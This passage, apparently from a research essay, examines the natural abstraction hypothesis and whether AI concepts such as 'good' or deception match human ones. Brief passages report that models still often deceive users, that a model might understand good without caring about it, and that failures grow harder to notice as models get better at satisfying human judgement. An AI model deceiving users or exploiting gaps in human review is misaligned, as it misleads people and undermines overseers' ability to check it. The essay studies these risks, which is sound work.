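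The defender's reason is that although a learner could do without natural abstractions, it might need exponentially more computation or data to predict equally well. Another commenter imagined both players of the game on the same board. Each would have to predict what the other will do, so the player that cares about halves would also have reason to learn about the rim and the middle.

These replies make the hypothesis testable, but a match between text embedding models is a weak test of it, because the models' goals and constraints differ very little. The requirement of general ability could also become a new excuse, since a defender can always say that a learner that failed to converge wasn't capable enough. To prevent this, researchers would have to decide in advance how capable a learner must be for the hypothesis to apply.

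A sceptic in the debate about AI safety research observed that nobody in 1600 had a correct formal concept of temperature, pressure or entropy. If our species is 200,000 years old, people lacked these supposedly natural concepts for 99.8% of its existence. A defender can reasonably reply that they lacked thermometers and the right data. But unless the hypothesis gives some idea of how much data and ability a concept requires, a concept's absence can never count against the hypothesis.

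### The case for urgency

Findings too weak to confirm the theory could still make it urgent if people are relying on convergence. The argument would go as follows:

1. People already rely on concepts matching between different models, or between models and people.
2. The evidence that they match comes mostly from ordinary inputs, with little or no search for cases where the match fails.
3. More powerful AI systems will meet unusual inputs and search hard for the options that score best.
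4. Only a theory can say in advance where the match will fail.

The first premise has some support. A researcher who links certain activations to deception in one model and then looks for their counterparts in another relies on both models having the same concept. One participant in the debate about AI safety research noted that activations involved in deceiving people might also help a model think about *other* deceptive agents. A match between two models on examples of lying would not show whether the matching activations were for deceiving people or for thinking about other deceptive agents.

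Some plans for making AI safe also depend on such a match. *Convergence of abstractions*, by the research group Dovetail, suggests that if a system's model of the world represents human values accurately enough, researchers could build a simpler component that points to this representation as the system's goal. Dovetail says this is far from a complete plan but could be a key stage in one. Wentworth's similar plan is to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and redirect the AI's search towards it.

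The second and third premises are stronger. Suppose that a model's concept of an acceptable plan agrees with ours in 1,000 randomly chosen cases. The true rate of disagreement could still be 0.3%, because a concept with that error rate would pass all 1,000 tests about 5% of the time. A system that searched a million plans could then meet 3,000 on which its concept and ours disagree, and it would favour those that it overrates. This can happen without anyone attacking the system. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that a classifier's concept of an apple also diverges from ours if someone optimises a picture to be as apple-like as possible.

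### Do people and AI systems share a concept of "good"?

The question matters most for the concept of "good". *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* reports that Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 3 has led some people to believe that training can find a general, and possibly natural, concept of good. If they are right, handing important decisions to AI systems would be safer than it seems, and retraining them to serve narrower goals might do harm. If the concept is only locally shared, an AI's idea of good could agree with ours in most situations and still fail when a powerful system optimises for it. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* leaves open which is true.

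The researcher known as Davidad is much more confident. In *Dialogue* (2026), a written conversation with Gabriel, who has run projects aimed at slowing AI progress, Davidad says language models grasped the natural abstraction of good sometime between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He thinks the most efficient way to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and make them more coherent.

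On this basis, Davidad argues that letting AI capabilities grow, including AI systems' ability to improve themselves, is now worth the risk. He would have said otherwise a year earlier, and Vendrov, in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, treats this as a large change of mind by someone who understands the dangers of AI unusually well. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Davidad says that current systems are probably "in the right basin", meaning that further development is likely to lead somewhere acceptable, but he still puts the risk at 5–8% and calls that unacceptable.

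His evidence is mostly long conversations with the models. He thinks question-and-answer tests miss the concept entirely, and that people with over 1,000 hours of experience can judge a new model in about two hours. He accepts that models still often deceive their users, and compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but makes mistakes in the exam. He also cites experiments in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it behave badly in general, which suggests the model has some broad concept of good and bad.

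Gabriel doubts that anyone, human or machine, has found a natural abstraction of good. If models had found one, he would expect them to help settle questions such as abortion, embryo selection and the concentration of power. He says they instead give contradictory answers that depend heavily on the prompt. He thinks "good" may be several concepts that people happen to bundle together. He also worries that long conversations with a model change a person's judgement of what is good and make it less reliable.

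Davidad replies that the concept could be simple but hard to apply, as with integrals. People could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. Gabriel answers that if morality were like integration, we would already have agreed solutions to whole classes of moral problems. Davidad predicts that the classic moral dilemmas will largely dissolve by 2032. That prediction can be tested, but its deadline is years after the decision he wants to base on the concept.

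Readers of both texts were also divided. One commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that human moral instincts are adaptations to living in large groups of mostly unrelated primates. If so, all human cultures could share the concept of good, but intelligent insects that lived in colonies might not. Another replies that instincts are different from concepts, since people understand both selfishness and altruism without being completely selfish or completely altruistic. A reader of *Dialogue* accepts that models are getting better at understanding good, but warns that a model might understand it without caring about it.

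A further comment on *Dialogue* suggests a test in which researchers put the same dilemmas to a model in many languages. Models may have learned what the dominant school of thought in their training data calls good, and that could vary with the language. The commenter says that earlier versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek moralised more about drug use when asked in Russian. If a model's verdicts changed with the language alone, it would probably be reproducing local opinion.

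Separating what is good from what people call good may help explain the disagreement. Learning what people call good helps a model predict human writing, and for familiar cases, what people call good may be close to a natural latent of the text. Almost any large collection of human writing shows that people condemn torturing someone for fun. But the writers in one collection may approve of embryo selection while those in another condemn it, so a model has no shared verdict to learn. On this account, an AI's concept of good would match ours on the easy cases and have nothing definite to match on the hard ones. Much of the evidence from pleasant conversations with AIs would come from the easy cases.

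### Theory or harsher experiments?

This account of "good" uses the theory to predict where a match will fail. But anyone could have made roughly the same prediction by noticing which moral questions people disagree about, so the account gives little support to the fourth premise, that we can't predict where a match will fail without a theory.

The record so far also counts against that premise. Experimenters, not theorists, found the known failures. They found adversarial examples by searching for them, and Smith and colleagues exposed the weakness of model stitching by building networks that shared no useful information. Park tested tasks one at a time to discover which ones stop a network from adding new cities to its map. Fort and colleagues even found a partial remedy for adversarial examples without a theory of abstraction.

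Wentworth argues that engineers who work by trial and error usually succeed only where a solid theory has already narrowed the options. That may be true of building something reliable, but it is less convincing for finding out where something breaks. Several useful experiments need no new theory. One could test an online commenter's prediction that convergence will weaken as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Such training often gets stuck in solutions that are only locally best, and these could differ between models. Researchers could translate a concept such as honesty between two models before and after this training, and search for inputs on which the translation fails.

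An experiment that finds no failures doesn't show that there are none, because a more capable system may search better. People also have to recognise a failure when it appears. They can tell that an apple is not a toaster, but they may not be able to tell whether a complicated plan is good. Gabriel makes the related point in *Dialogue* that failures become harder to notice as models get better at satisfying human judgement.

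Experiments are therefore weakest as evidence about systems much more capable than any yet tested, and about concepts with no agreed answers. A theory could help most in these cases, but the present one does not, because the translation theorem requires equal predictions. So the fourth premise is too strong. It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that experiments alone cannot establish where concepts will match in future systems. That claim makes some theory urgent, but the theory needed could equally be one of how networks learn.

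### Could the theory arrive in time?

An urgent problem is a reason to work on a particular solution only if that solution could be ready in time. At the end of 2025, Wentworth and Lorell were still looking for the step after natural latents, and few others were looking for it. The entry on natural abstractions in a survey of AI safety research estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the subject full time.

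In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell estimated that they would have to be three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. A critic of the 2025 update thinks this assumed that about ten years remained. If so, the work would take 30 to 40 years at their 2024 pace. The critic sees little progress since then, and another commenter says the two researchers now understand some extremely simple cases a bit better. A third finds it plausible that only about five years remain before AI reaches a critical point.

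More researchers might speed up the work, but the gain is uncertain while nobody knows the next step. AI systems could also do some of the work, and Wentworth expects to delegate to them if time is short. But he thinks human understanding will remain the bottleneck, because people must be able to tell real progress from work that only looks good. Checking mathematics can be slow even when people wrote it, as it was for the first proof about stochastic natural latents.

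A complete theory within five years therefore looks unlikely, but engineers would still benefit from a narrower result, such as a version of the translation theorem that set a limit on how far two models' predictions can differ before a given concept stops translating. The existing theorem's guarantee can fail when two models' predictions differ on rare cases, so researchers could already collect the inputs on which the predictions differ most and test the translated concepts on those first.
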